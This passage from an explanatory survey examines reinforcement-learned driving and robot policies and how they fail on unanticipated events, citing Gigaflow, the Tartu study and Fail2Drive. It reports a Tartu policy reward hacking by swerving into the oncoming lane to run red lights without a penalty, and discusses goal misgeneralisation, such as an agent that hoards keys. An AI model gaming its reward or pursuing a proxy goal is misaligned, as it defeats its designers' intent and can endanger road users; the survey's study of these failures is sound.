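At the University of Tartu in Estonia, Sisask and colleagues set out to reproduce Gigaflow's approach so that they could eventually drive a real car through the city. They trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode lasted 20 to 40 seconds and placed 32 vehicles in a square 200 metres across. It also included as many as 48 stationary vehicles, and pedestrians who crossed the road on fixed paths.

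The researchers trained two networks with about 600,000 weights each, a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. One was a Deep Sets network, which summarises nearby objects by keeping the highest value of each feature. The other was a Transformer, which can relate each object to all the others. Each trained for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. The Deep Sets network was faster and processed 630 years of driving in that time, compared with 57 for the Transformer.

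They then tested both networks in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with its own maps and vehicle physics. The table gives results on the CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 test routes. Lower is better for the rates in the last three rows.

| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score (0–100) | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Share of route completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| Penalty factor (1 means no infractions) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
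| Collisions with vehicles | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Red-light violations | 1.18 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign violations | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The driving score multiplies the completed share of each route by the penalty factor. The Transformer's score of 29 reflects a low penalty factor, mainly because it ran red lights and stop signs. Across three sets of CARLA routes, it collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy.

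The policies also failed to finish many routes. They left the planned route in 45 per cent of scenarios, often when stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint, and got stuck in 17 per cent. In some cases, a policy met an oncoming car while overtaking, both braked, and neither moved again. In others, it stopped halfway through a tight turn that it had room to complete. Sisask and colleagues suspect that turns of this shape were out of distribution, because the policies had trained only on Tartu's streets, whereas Gigaflow's had trained on CARLA maps.

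The researchers also left light poles out of what the policy could observe, because CARLA represents a pole as a box that extends over the lane. The policy occasionally drove into poles.

At first, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA. In the training simulator, steering and acceleration commands took effect exactly as given, but CARLA's vehicles respond in more complicated ways. The researchers solved this by multiplying each vehicle's steering and acceleration commands by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Gigaflow had used similar variation but let the policy observe it. The Tartu study hid the factors, so a policy had to adjust to how the car actually responded.

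As with the *MonoRace* drone, broad training helped the policy handle an unexpected event whose effect was familiar. The car turned or accelerated a little more or less than expected, and the policy could correct this at the next step. It had no way to correct for a light pole that it could not observe.

### Traffic rules that did and did not emerge

The Tartu reward left out many traffic rules, so the researchers tested which of these the Transformer had still learned. It learned to turn from the correct lane, failing in one of 128 constructed scenarios, but it usually changed lanes only one to three seconds before a left turn.

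The researchers also tested giving way, in 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a line where it should yield. There were no crashes, but in 59 per cent of cases the main-road car gave way to the side-road car. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scenario. The copies of the policy avoided each other without visibly using the legal rule. A person on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait, so the same behaviour could cause a crash in traffic that includes human drivers.

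The policy did not treat pedestrians consistently either. It stopped for 39 per cent of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14 per cent of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent, and cut across in front in 15 per cent.

The researchers watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62 per cent, no other vehicle required the car to wait. In another 24 per cent, the policy stopped for traffic but in the wrong place, before or after the sign. The remaining 14 per cent were dangerous. The reward explains much of this, because the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs and the researchers had deliberately set no penalty for driving across either.

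They also inspected 110 red-light violations. About 84 per cent occurred because the training simulator and CARLA define a violation differently. The simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red, whereas CARLA also counts a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes. In the other 16 per cent, about 18 cases, the policy was reward hacking. The penalised line covered only the lane leading into the junction, so the policy swerved into the oncoming lane to drive round the line and ran the red light without a penalty.

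A policy trained with a penalty for running red lights had learned to run them on the wrong side of the road. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights. Sisask and colleagues believe its designers wrote the rule in much the same way, and have no explanation for the difference. They propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red, which is easy to write now that the behavior has been observed. They cannot yet write a reward for yielding because they have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded.

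Reward randomisation produced the intended mixture of drivers. In 49 per cent of collisions late in training, one of the cars had a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range. If collisions were unrelated to the penalty, about 19 per cent would involve such a car. The other driver's penalty made little difference, which suggests a limit to how far one careful driver can compensate for a reckless one.

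The Tartu policies have not yet driven a real car, and Sisask and colleagues consider their collision rates too high for one. Training also assumed perfect observation, with nothing hidden behind walls or parked vehicles. Such training gives a policy no incentive to slow down for a cyclist who might be behind a van, because in the simulator the policy's input would have included any cyclist there.

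### Robots in the physical world

Legged robots provide some of the best evidence that a policy can cope with conditions missing from its simulator. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. It then walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water, none of which were in its training. The policy used no camera, only measurements from the robot's joints and body. In those measurements, snow shows up as a foot sinking or slipping, which resembles disturbances from training on hard ground.

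Two years later, Miki, Lee and colleagues added sensors that map the ground ahead (*Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild*, 2022). Their robot completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for human walkers. Legged robots can also learn without a simulator. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) describes a four-legged robot that learned to walk in about 20 minutes of real-world practice.

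The leading result in agile flight is still the *MonoRace* drone's victory in Abu Dhabi. That test was on a closed course, and the drone's trouble in the race against other drones shows that its success depended heavily on flying alone.

Researchers can train robot arms on real objects because a failed grasp usually does little damage. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained a Q-function on more than 580,000 real grasp attempts. They reported a 96 per cent success rate on objects not used in training, a rate that is acceptable when the arm can retry a failed grasp.

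Robots in more recent work need far less practice. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained camera-guided arms on tasks such as precision assembly. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the hardware, the arms succeeded almost every time, and on average about twice as often as arms using policies trained by imitation. A person stepped in to correct the arm during training, and each policy learned a single task.

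The company Physical Intelligence has applied reinforcement learning to a large robot model already trained on other data. Its paper *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) describes robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, learning from the robot's own attempts more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Real homes are a more open setting than a laboratory bench, but a mistake in folding laundry does little harm.

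### Public roads and commercial fleets

Xiaomi has run DriveRL on a small fleet of vehicles in real traffic. For this version, the engineers trained the policy with self-play on the company's own recordings, and added imperfect sensor readings to the inputs so that it would learn to handle them. Separate programs on the vehicle detect other road users and map the lanes, and the policy then chooses how to drive. The technical report describes a demonstration on a crowded city road, with a link to a video, which shows that the policy can drive in dense traffic. The report gives no mileage, number of human interventions or collision figures for the road tests, so it does not show how often the policy fails.

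PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, says it, too, trains them with self-play. Its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the method as preparation for unexpected moments, such as when a driver hesitates on a slip road and then darts out, or drifts across the lane while texting. These events are rare and dangerous, and self-play may well be a good way to practise handling them. They are also known unknowns, since the company can describe them. PlusAI adds that the greatest danger comes from combinations of such events, which self-play can also produce.

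PlusAI also uses reinforcement learning to control the simulated traffic around a vehicle under test. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for cars and articulated lorries entirely in artificial motorway scenes. They then tested it on 512 scenes from real motorways, where it reached the goal without a collision 96.3 per cent of the time. A company could use such a policy in its safety tests without letting it drive a real truck.

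In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Waymo researchers Lu, Fu and colleagues (2023) combined reinforcement learning with imitation of more than 100,000 miles of human driving. In the most difficult simulated scenarios, their policy failed over 38 per cent less often than one trained by imitation alone. This result does not show whether Waymo's cars use a policy trained this way. A fleet's accident record can be treated as evidence about reinforcement learning only if it is known which parts of the cars' software were trained with it.

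## What the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes about the world

The reinforcement-learned policies described so far all come from the same mathematical problem of finding the policy with the highest average return in a Markov decision process. Lehman and colleagues argue that this formulation leaves no room for unanticipated events. Each of its assumptions is convenient and often harmless, but together they describe a world in which no new kind of event ever occurs.

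### One fixed world, cut into episodes

A standard Markov decision process has fixed transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a). Most of the theory also assumes that a policy is trained and used in the same environment. If that were true, a policy would earn the same average return on the street as it did in training. Both assumptions fail if, for example, electric scooters arrive in a city after training.

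Training also divides time into episodes that do not affect each other. The Tartu policies drove for 20 to 40 seconds and then started afresh. A real car starts each trip where the last one ended, with the same wear on its tyres. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a robot that finishes its task slightly faster by putting more wear on its motors. The wear barely reduces the reward within one episode, so training reinforces this behaviour, and the damage builds up over the robot's life.

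Another difference after release is that many cars run the same policy. If each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing on any given day, and the crashes are independent, the fleet has about one crash a day. If the crashes instead all come from a rare kind of weather that the policy cannot handle, the fleet has none for about three years and then 1,000 on the same day. The average return is the same in both cases, so training that maximises the average does nothing to prevent the second.

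Researchers have relaxed these assumptions in many ways. In a bounded-parameter Markov decision process, for example, the designer gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single figure, such as a 60 to 90 per cent chance that an oncoming driver gives way. Lehman and colleagues object that nearly all such extensions still require a researcher to specify in advance, in numbers, how the world may vary. A range for how often drivers give way would not account for an unanticipated event such as meeting a trailer loaded with traffic lights.

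The claim that the formalism excludes unanticipated events by definition is too strong, because the definition of a Markov decision process doesn't limit what a state can contain. A state could include the date and everything else about the world, and the transition probabilities could then cover the invention of the scooter. The problem arises in training a policy, because a simulator has to produce the next state, and its programmers can only write code for things they have thought of.

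### Training a policy to adapt

An obvious response is to train the policy to adapt. In meta-learning, a policy trains on many tasks drawn at random from a large collection and learns to identify the current one. A driving policy that brakes lightly to test how slippery the road is does this on a small scale.

According to Lehman and colleagues, the best possible policy in this setting takes whatever actions reveal the task most quickly, then carries out a solution it has already practised. It never has to work out a new solution, because training covered every kind of task many times. Researchers must describe a collection of worlds instead of a single one, and training does not prepare the policy for a world that differs in kind from all of them.

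Continual learning lets a policy keep changing after release. Research on it has focused less on coping with unfamiliar situations than on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. A fleet that kept learning could probably adapt to scooters, which is an advantage over a fixed policy. But it would have to learn from actual encounters, including bad ones, and someone must already have written a reward that scores those as bad. In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues knew of no case where either approach had handled many new kinds of situation over a long deployment.

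*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) makes a related criticism, arguing that researchers should treat learning as adaptation rather than as finding the solution to a task. Adaptation would better describe what a car in a changing city needs, but engineers would still need a way to achieve it.

### Distant harms and rare harms

The return also gives very little weight to harms that occur long after the action that causes them. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, an outcome 60 seconds away is 600 steps away, and its weight is 0.99^600, or about 0.0024. Suppose a car with a nearly empty battery is approaching a charging station. If it stops, it loses 3 points for delayed progress. If it drives on, it will come to a halt in a fast lane a minute later and receive a penalty of 1,000 points. Discounting reduces that penalty to 2.4 points,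 less than the loss from stopping, so the policy with the highest return is to drive on.

Engineers can raise the discount factor. At 0.999, the same outcome has a weight of 0.55, but an outcome an hour away still has almost no weight. Higher values also make estimates of the return noisier and slow learning. Some algorithms avoid discounting by maximising the average reward over an endless run. As Lehman and colleagues point out, the theory behind these algorithms often assumes that the learner can recover from any failure, which is not true of a car crash. The short horizon is probably a minor problem for driving, since most collisions happen within seconds of the decisions that cause them. It matters more for slow harms such as motor wear.

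Maximizing average reward can preserve behavior that causes rare but serious harm. Suppose a driving policy gains 0.1 points per trip by entering junctions slightly too fast. Once in 100,000 trips, an event occurs in which the extra speed causes a crash, and the policy loses 1,000 points. The average loss is 1,000 / 100,000 = 0.01 points per trip, a tenth of the gain, so training keeps the behavior.

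Engineers who know about the event can correct this by setting the crash penalty at 20,000 points, since the habit no longer raises the average score once the penalty exceeds 10,000. Large simulators also make up for the event's rarity. Gigaflow's 1.6 billion simulated kilometres would amount to 160 million ten-kilometre trips, enough for about 1,600 such events.

If the simulator does not contain an event, the measured loss from that event is zero, even if the engineers raise its penalty to a million points or simulate a thousand times as many trips. Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes does not help either, because those outcomes come from the same simulator.

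Training may still remove the habit, because entering junctions too fast also causes crashes with simulated cyclists and pedestrians. If these crashes reduce the reward by more than 0.1 points per trip on average, the policy will learn to slow down, which will also make it safer in the missing event. Broad training can protect against events that nobody listed in this way when the habits that are dangerous in those events are also penalized in simulation.

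Lehman and colleagues worry about the opposite case, where a safety margin earns no reward in any simulated event, so training gradually removes it. They compare this to the mortgage crisis of 2007, which came partly from models that assumed high-risk borrowers would not default in large numbers at the same time. Financial firms optimised against those models as if the risk were under control.

### Probabilities for events nobody has thought of

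Milton Friedman objected to Knight that we may treat people as if they gave every possible event a probability. An engineer can apply the same idea in practice. If she suspects that fast driving at junctions is dangerous in ways she cannot list, she can deduct 0.15 points per trip for it. The deduction outweighs the 0.1 points gained by driving fast, so the policy will slow down. She has acted as if unlisted events reduced the score by 0.15 points per trip, without having to describe any of them.

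Lehman and colleagues reply that Friedman's view in effect blames people for failing to foresee everything. In machine learning, they add, it blames the experimenter for leaving the event out of the training environment. They ask what basis a caveman would have for estimating the year someone would invent the graphics processor.

*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* gives a similar example, in which someone 200 years ago has to guess whether physics will be the fastest-moving science of 2023. They could reserve some probability for sciences that did not exist yet, but they would have to choose the number by reasoning about their own ignorance, because they could not have imagined computer science.

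The reply is right that such a number can do little. Deducting points works for the engineer because she already suspects a particular habit. With the traffic lights on the trailer, the dangerous habit is obeying traffic lights, which she can hardly penalize because the car must obey real ones.

Part of the disagreement is about what "Knightian uncertainty" means. Some researchers use the term when they have a set of possible probabilities and do not know which is right. *Research on Optimal Control Problem Based on Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty* (2025) and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) both use it this way. The second paper describes an agent that chooses repeatedly between two options. Each option's probability of giving a reward changes at every step, and the agent knows only that it lies between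 0.3 and 0.7 for one option and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The agent picks the second option, which has the better worst case, even if the first has been giving rewards more often. This is sensible if an opponent may be setting the probabilities, but someone still had to supply the options and the ranges.

In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) question whether disastrous surprises require a changing world. An event may have had the same small probability all along, while people believed it was impossible and overestimated the reward of the action that led to it. In their model, people's picture of the world contains the same states and actions as the real world. If a person is unaware of a state, the model still includes it in their picture, but with zero probability of being reached.

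The same device applies to the junction example, where leaving the event out of the simulator had the same effect on training as including it with a probability of zero. Friedman could therefore say that the engineers gave the event a probability, even though none of them chose zero. They could not have checked that value without first thinking of the event.

### Scale and evolution

Many researchers expect a more practical solution, in which large networks trained on enough varied data generalise to situations nobody listed. The robots that walked through snow after training on simulated hard ground support this view. As Lehman and colleagues concede, so do large language models, which behave usefully in a huge range of situations. That may be enough for much ordinary work.

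Their main reply is that no theory gives a reason to expect sensible behaviour far from the training data. They imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. If an unknown species shares features with the edible ones, the network may classify it as edible, although the sensible choice is not to eat it. The example is good, but it also shows that a general response can deal with a surprise, because the agent loses almost nothing by refusing every unknown mushroom. A car has no response as safe as this, since stopping in a fast lane can itself cause a crash.

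Lehman and colleagues also pointed to failures of language models, including on the ARC puzzles, in which a system must infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. They noted that language models had failed at these puzzles until recently. François Chollet, who devised the test, had already reported a high score by o3 in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). This suggests that such failures may not be permanent, though mistakes in driving can do damage, unlike wrong answers to a puzzle, and a driver has much less time to think.

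Lehman and colleagues cite evolution as evidence that something better is possible. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and spread rapidly, even though the lakes were unlike the place where they had evolved. Evolution keeps producing different ways of living, and the ones that fail die out. Engineers, by contrast, mostly collect the problems they can anticipate and train one policy on them.

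The mussels show that an organism can cope with a world it was not adapted to. Evolution is less attractive as a method for cars, because it works through deaths. Even a long record of survival is no guarantee, since the trilobites died out after more than 200 million years. Lehman and colleagues suggest a gentler version, in which engineers train many different policies and discard those that fail on unusual test cases, which people or language models would write. This keeps the failures off the road, but the tests only cover situations that a person or a program has come up with.

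### A learner whose awareness grows

Zhu and colleagues tried to include unanticipated states in the mathematics. They define the learner's "aware domain" as the set of states for which it has values. Their example is a spacecraft that has explored its home planet and then leaves it.

When the learner reaches a state outside the aware domain, it has no Q values to compare, so it averages each action's value over all the known states and picks the action with the highest average. Suppose braking has values of 4, 6 and 2 in three known states, an average of 4, and holding speed has values of 5, 1 and 3, an average of 3. The learner then brakes in the unknown state. After the episode, it adds the state to the aware domain with average values, which a form of Q-learning corrects on later visits.

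The proof needs these starting values to be high enough, and the assumption that an unknown state is very unlikely to be worth more than the average known one ensures that they are. Zhu and colleagues show that multiplying the averages by any number below 1 can break this part of the proof, so an engineer who lowered the values of unfamiliar states to make a car cautious could lose the guarantee.

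They measure success by regret, which is the total reward lost over all episodes compared with the best possible policy. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

The last term appears because the algorithm starts without knowing all the states. Once T is very large, the bound grows in proportion to √T, so quadrupling the number of episodes doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per episode.

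This guarantee is informative only after a great many episodes. Suppose the earlier junction example, with its 1,000 states and five actions, has episodes of 100 steps and at most one point of reward per step. No policy can then lose more than 100 points in an episode, and the bound on the average loss falls below 100 only after about 19 billion episodes. At ten seconds each, these would take 6,000 years. Such bounds describe the worst case, however, and learning can be much faster in practice.

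The remaining assumptions fit a city street badly. They require that the learner's set of actions never grows and that every action has some chance of leading from any state to any other. For a guarantee to hold with 95 per cent probability over a million episodes of 100 steps, that chance must be at least 4 in 100,000. Braking gently at forty metres would need at least this chance of putting the car in each of the other states on the list a tenth of a second later.

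This assumption allows Zhu and colleagues to prove that the learner will very probably meet every state within the first √T of T episodes, or 1,000 out of a million. Because new states run out early, their model describes a closed world that the learner has not finished exploring, whereas an open world keeps producing new kinds of state.

Halpern, Rong and Saxena studied a closely related problem in *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014), before Zhu and colleagues presented their model as the first of its kind. Halpern and colleagues saw unknown states as a minor difficulty because an existing algorithm, R-MAX, could deal with them. R-MAX assumes that any action it has not tried often enough earns the maximum reward, so it tries the action and learns the actual reward.

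Unknown actions are harder to handle. Halpern and colleagues count a useful sequence of basic movements as an action. For a car, mounting the kerb to let an ambulance through might be an action its designers never considered. Their learner can use a step to explore, which may reveal a new action. If the chance of discovery shrinks too quickly, no algorithm can guarantee that the learner will learn to act well. For example, if the chance is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, the learner will more likely than not never find the action.

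### Regret and the first fatal encounter

A guarantee of low long-run regret permits any number of disasters, provided they become rare enough. A learner might crash in each of its first 1,000 episodes, losing 100 points each time, and then drive perfectly for the next 999,000. Its average regret over the million episodes would be 0.1 points.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the usual goal of low average regret implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. They instead measure performance by multiplying together the probabilities of getting through each step without an irreparable error.

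A system can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. Imagine a car whose risk of a fatal crash is 1/2 on its first trip, 1/3 on its second, 1/4 on its third and so on. Over 1,000 trips, these risks average about 0.65 per cent, and the average keeps falling. The chance of surviving all 1,000 trips is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which comes to 1 in 1,001.

A better algorithm cannot remove the problem if it has no information about an action before trying it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One untried action leads to high reward for ever and another to low reward for ever, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which is which. Most theory avoids this by assuming that the learner can recover from every error, for example because each episode starts afresh.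 Some theorists compare the learner only with the best it could still do from its current situation, so a learner stuck with low reward for ever would still be rated as performing perfectly.

Other theorists tell the learner in advance what is safe. Plaut and colleagues instead let it ask a mentor, such as a backup driver. They prove that the learner can come to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even when some errors are fatal. The proof assumes that advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, and that standard methods could learn the mentor's way of acting in a setting without catastrophes. The 2024 paper had shown that under the first assumption alone, the learner in the worst case either keeps asking or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

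The guarantee's bound on average regret also shrinks slowly when a situation takes many numbers to describe. With n numbers, it shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is now the number of steps. With ten numbers, halving the bound takes about four million times as much experience. The learner also might not ask about the traffic lights on the trailer, because to a camera they may look almost the same as lights at a junction, about which the mentor has already given advice.

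Engineers can avoid most of these difficulties during training, because a crash in a simulator does no harm and the next episode starts over. Regret is a reasonable measure there. Plaut and colleagues accept this, but they expect sufficiently general agents to encounter new situations after release. The simulator does not include unanticipated events, so the policy first encounters them on a real road, where a fatal error ends the learning.

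## What a trained policy does when an unanticipated event occurs

Ten times a second, a trained policy receives a set of numbers from the car's sensors and must return an action, even if nothing like those numbers occurred in training. The result of an unanticipated event depends on how much of the event those numbers capture, which action the policy returns, and how that action affects the surrounding traffic.

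### A school bus that looks like a lorry

A hypothetical policy might receive every object as a box with a position, a size and a speed. Some real policies come close to this. Sisask and colleagues left object type out of their policies' input because their car's perception software does not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. They expect the network to infer the type from an object's size or speed when the type matters.

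In training, the hypothetical policy often met lorries parked at the kerb and earned reward for overtaking them. Its developers then take it to an American town, where a school bus has stopped to let children off, a situation none of them had anticipated. The bus has extended its stop sign and its red lights are flashing, which means that traffic must wait.

The car's cameras record the arm and the lights, but the policy's input has no place for them. It receives a stationary box 11 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, 40 metres ahead. A parked lorry would produce the same numbers, so the policy returns the same action and the car overtakes. A policy with some memory might do better, because the bus was moving a few seconds earlier, but so is a lorry that has just pulled in to make a delivery. (Real robotaxis have passed stopped school buses too, though not necessarily for this reason.)

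A heavier penalty would not solve the problem. Suppose overtaking a parked lorry earns 3 points on average and waiting behind one earns 0.5. The engineers learn about school buses, add them to the simulator as one in every 1,000 stopped vehicles, and set a penalty of 500 points for passing one. The policy cannot tell the two apart, so it learns only the average value of overtaking. That is 0.999 × 3 − 0.001 × 500, or about 2.5 points, so it keeps overtaking. With a penalty of 5,000 points, the average falls to about −2, and the policy waits behind every parked lorry. No reward can make it overtake lorries and wait behind school buses until the engineers add the bus's arm or lights to the input.

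Treating different things alike can also protect a machine, as when the four-legged robot handled snow with responses it had practised on simulated hard ground. An input that leaves out detail can help or harm, depending on whether the familiar response suits the new event.

### From the sensors to the next state

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on how learned driving fails. It tests seven driving networks in the CARLA simulator on 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains something absent from standard CARLA scenes, such as hay bales across the road or a zebra walking across it in place of a pedestrian. The paper does not describe any of the seven networks as trained by reinforcement learning, so its results concern learned driving in general.

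Sometimes the part of the system that chooses the action gets no information about an event. TransFuser++, a network that uses cameras and a laser scanner (lidar), drove into large obstacles that it had not marked as objects, although they were clearly visible in the lidar data. Two of the networks were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat human, than to pigs and crocodiles, which they often misclassified or ignored. In a simpler case, the Tartu policies could not observe the light poles.

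The network mistakes other events for something familiar. In one scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed across it. SimLingo, a network that combines a camera with a language model, adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle there. When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo often described a nonexistent car or cyclist in its language output, and hit someone in 87 per cent of cases.

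The network may also detect the event correctly and return a bad action. In one scene, TransFuser++ recognised a vehicle blocking the whole road and still planned to continue at full speed. Training constrains a network's output only near the training data. Suppose a policy has learned to pass an obstacle in its lane by moving the car sideways by half the obstacle's width plus 1.5 metres. For a lorry 2.5 metres wide, the car moves 2.75 metres sideways. If the network applies the same rule to a row of hay bales 7 metres wide, the car will move 5 metres sideways and probably leave the road. It should stop, but no training example showed how wide an obstacle must be before the car should stop instead of passing.

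A trained policy is also limited to a fixed list of actions. The Tartu policies choose among 13 steering angles and seven levels of acceleration, and they can brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, roughly half of what tyres allow on a dry road. They cannot sound a horn, switch on hazard lights or call for help.

Each action then changes the situation the policy faces next. Suppose the hypothetical car has the same braking limit and overtakes the school bus at 30 kilometres an hour. A child steps out from in front of the bus, 5 metres ahead of the car. The policy's input represents the child as a box in the car's path, and a tenth of a second later the policy brakes as hard as it can. The car is still travelling at about 22 kilometres an hour when it reaches the child. Braking was the correct reaction, but the policy had already chosen to pass the bus at a speed from which the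 car could not stop in time.

### Skilful driving towards the wrong goal

A policy can also keep its skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes this from an ordinary loss of ability. For example, an agent might still avoid obstacles competently but navigate to the wrong place.

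*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an experiment in which a policy earned reward for opening boxes with keys in a game. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was a good way to open boxes. When the researchers supplied plenty of keys, the policy skilfully collected far more than it could use.

*CoinRun* (2023) defines goal misgeneralisation relative to the intended reward, R. It occurs if, for some other reward R′, the policy behaves as if it were maximising R′ in both the training environments and the new ones, but this coincides with maximising R only in the training environments. In the game, R counts boxes opened and R′ counts keys collected.

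A modified school bus example also illustrates this. Suppose the engineers add the stop arm to the policy's input and penalise passing any bus that has its arm out. In every simulated scene, the bus happens to be ahead of the car in the same lane. A policy that has learned to wait behind stopped buses therefore gets the same reward as one that has learned to wait whenever a bus has its arm out. Then, on an undivided road, a bus stops on the opposite side with its arm out. American traffic law generally requires the car to stop here too, but the policy that has learned only to wait behind stopped buses drives smoothly past.

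The reward was correct in this case and would have penalised the mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) emphasises failures that occur despite a correct reward, and its definition also requires that the system be able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting. The improved policy meets that condition because it can detect the arm and stop. The original policy received only boxes and does not meet it, so its failure came from its input.

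According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), the problem arises only if training was not diverse enough or some proxy tracked the intended goal in training but not later. Here, a few simulated buses on the opposite side would distinguish the two rules. An engineer would first have to notice that the bus is on the same side in every existing scene, which is easy to overlook when the policy's scores are excellent.

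Goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can use its skill to reach very bad states. It also needs a different remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a planner with poor predictions and a biased estimate of reward. Better predictions would reduce its incompetent failures, but could make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. A driving policy with a good model of the world might therefore still fail to stop for the bus.

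It is less certain how far the idea applies to driving. The best-known demonstrations come from simple video games, and a model-free network that maps boxes to steering angles need not contain anything like a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the problem to image classifiers and other supervised models that rely on unreliable features. The bus on the opposite side may be simpler to describe this way, as a case where the network used the bus's lane as its cue when it should have used the arm.

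### How far performance falls

The seven networks that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested had success rates that were on average 22.8 per cent lower, in relative terms, on the routes with something new. TransFuser++, for example, fell from 78.5 to 61.1 per cent. PlanT 2.0, which receives exact object positions from the simulator, had the highest success rate on familiar routes, at 85.0 per cent, but fell to 58.0 per cent on the new ones.

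The size of the drop depended heavily on what was new. The table shows average scores for the four strongest networks, where the score combines success rate with driving quality.

| What the new route required | Average drop in score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour rare in training, such as waiting at a fully blocked road | 53.6% |
| Steering round an unfamiliar obstacle or layout | 33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping for an unfamiliar object | 7.2% |
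| Ignoring something irrelevant | Small |

Small changes sometimes had large effects. PlanT 2.0 scored a perfect 100 at roadworks, but 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the main sign instead. Each network had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a particular cue, without learning that part of the road was closed.

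Gerstenecker and colleagues also ran a rule-based program, whose success rate fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 per cent. The program had exact positions, and the researchers had extended it to cover the new scenarios, so its result shows that the routes could be completed, not that rules handle surprises better. Learned networks can also recover some of their lost performance. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), further training on simulated drives improved SimLingo's results on the new routes and kept it competitive on the familiar ones.

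*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained three policies by reinforcement learning in one CARLA town and tested them in four others. Their success rates dropped substantially, to averages of 14.3, 6.8 and 5.8 per cent. The policy with the lowest success rate, which used a vision-language model to judge risk during training, had the slowest collisions, averaging 4.9 kilometres an hour compared with about 11 for the other two. In one of the four towns, though, it too collided at 11 kilometres an hour.

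Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found almost the reverse. They trained a policy with soft actor-critic in one CARLA town, in heavy rain and fog at night. It succeeded in 91.2 per cent of drives there and in 100 per cent in Town 5, where it had not been trained. Town 5 was among the hardest places for the *DriveVLM-RL* policies, but since this policy did better there than in its training town, its test in Town 5 was probably easier. In another town, success rates ranged from 72.1 to 85.0 per cent, and the highest required adapting the policy to that town.

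Reinforcement learning can also improve driving on routes not used for practice. In *MindDrive* (2025), it raised a driving model's success rate over imitation by 9.09 per cent on the practice routes and by 4.7 per cent on the others, so about half of the improvement carried over. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a similar result for a model-based method, with comparable scores in unseen and familiar scenes.

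Some policies have also driven well in simulations of cities they were not trained on. The Transformer from the Tartu study, trained on the map of a single city, scored 96.35 on Gigaflow's composite measure in scenes that Waymo had recorded on American roads. That is less than three points below the score for the human drivers' recorded paths. Gigaflow's own policy, trained on artificial maps, scored higher than the Transformer. This transfer is less surprising given that streets in different countries have much in common once a simulator reduces them to lines and boxes, but it is still useful for a company that wants to expand.

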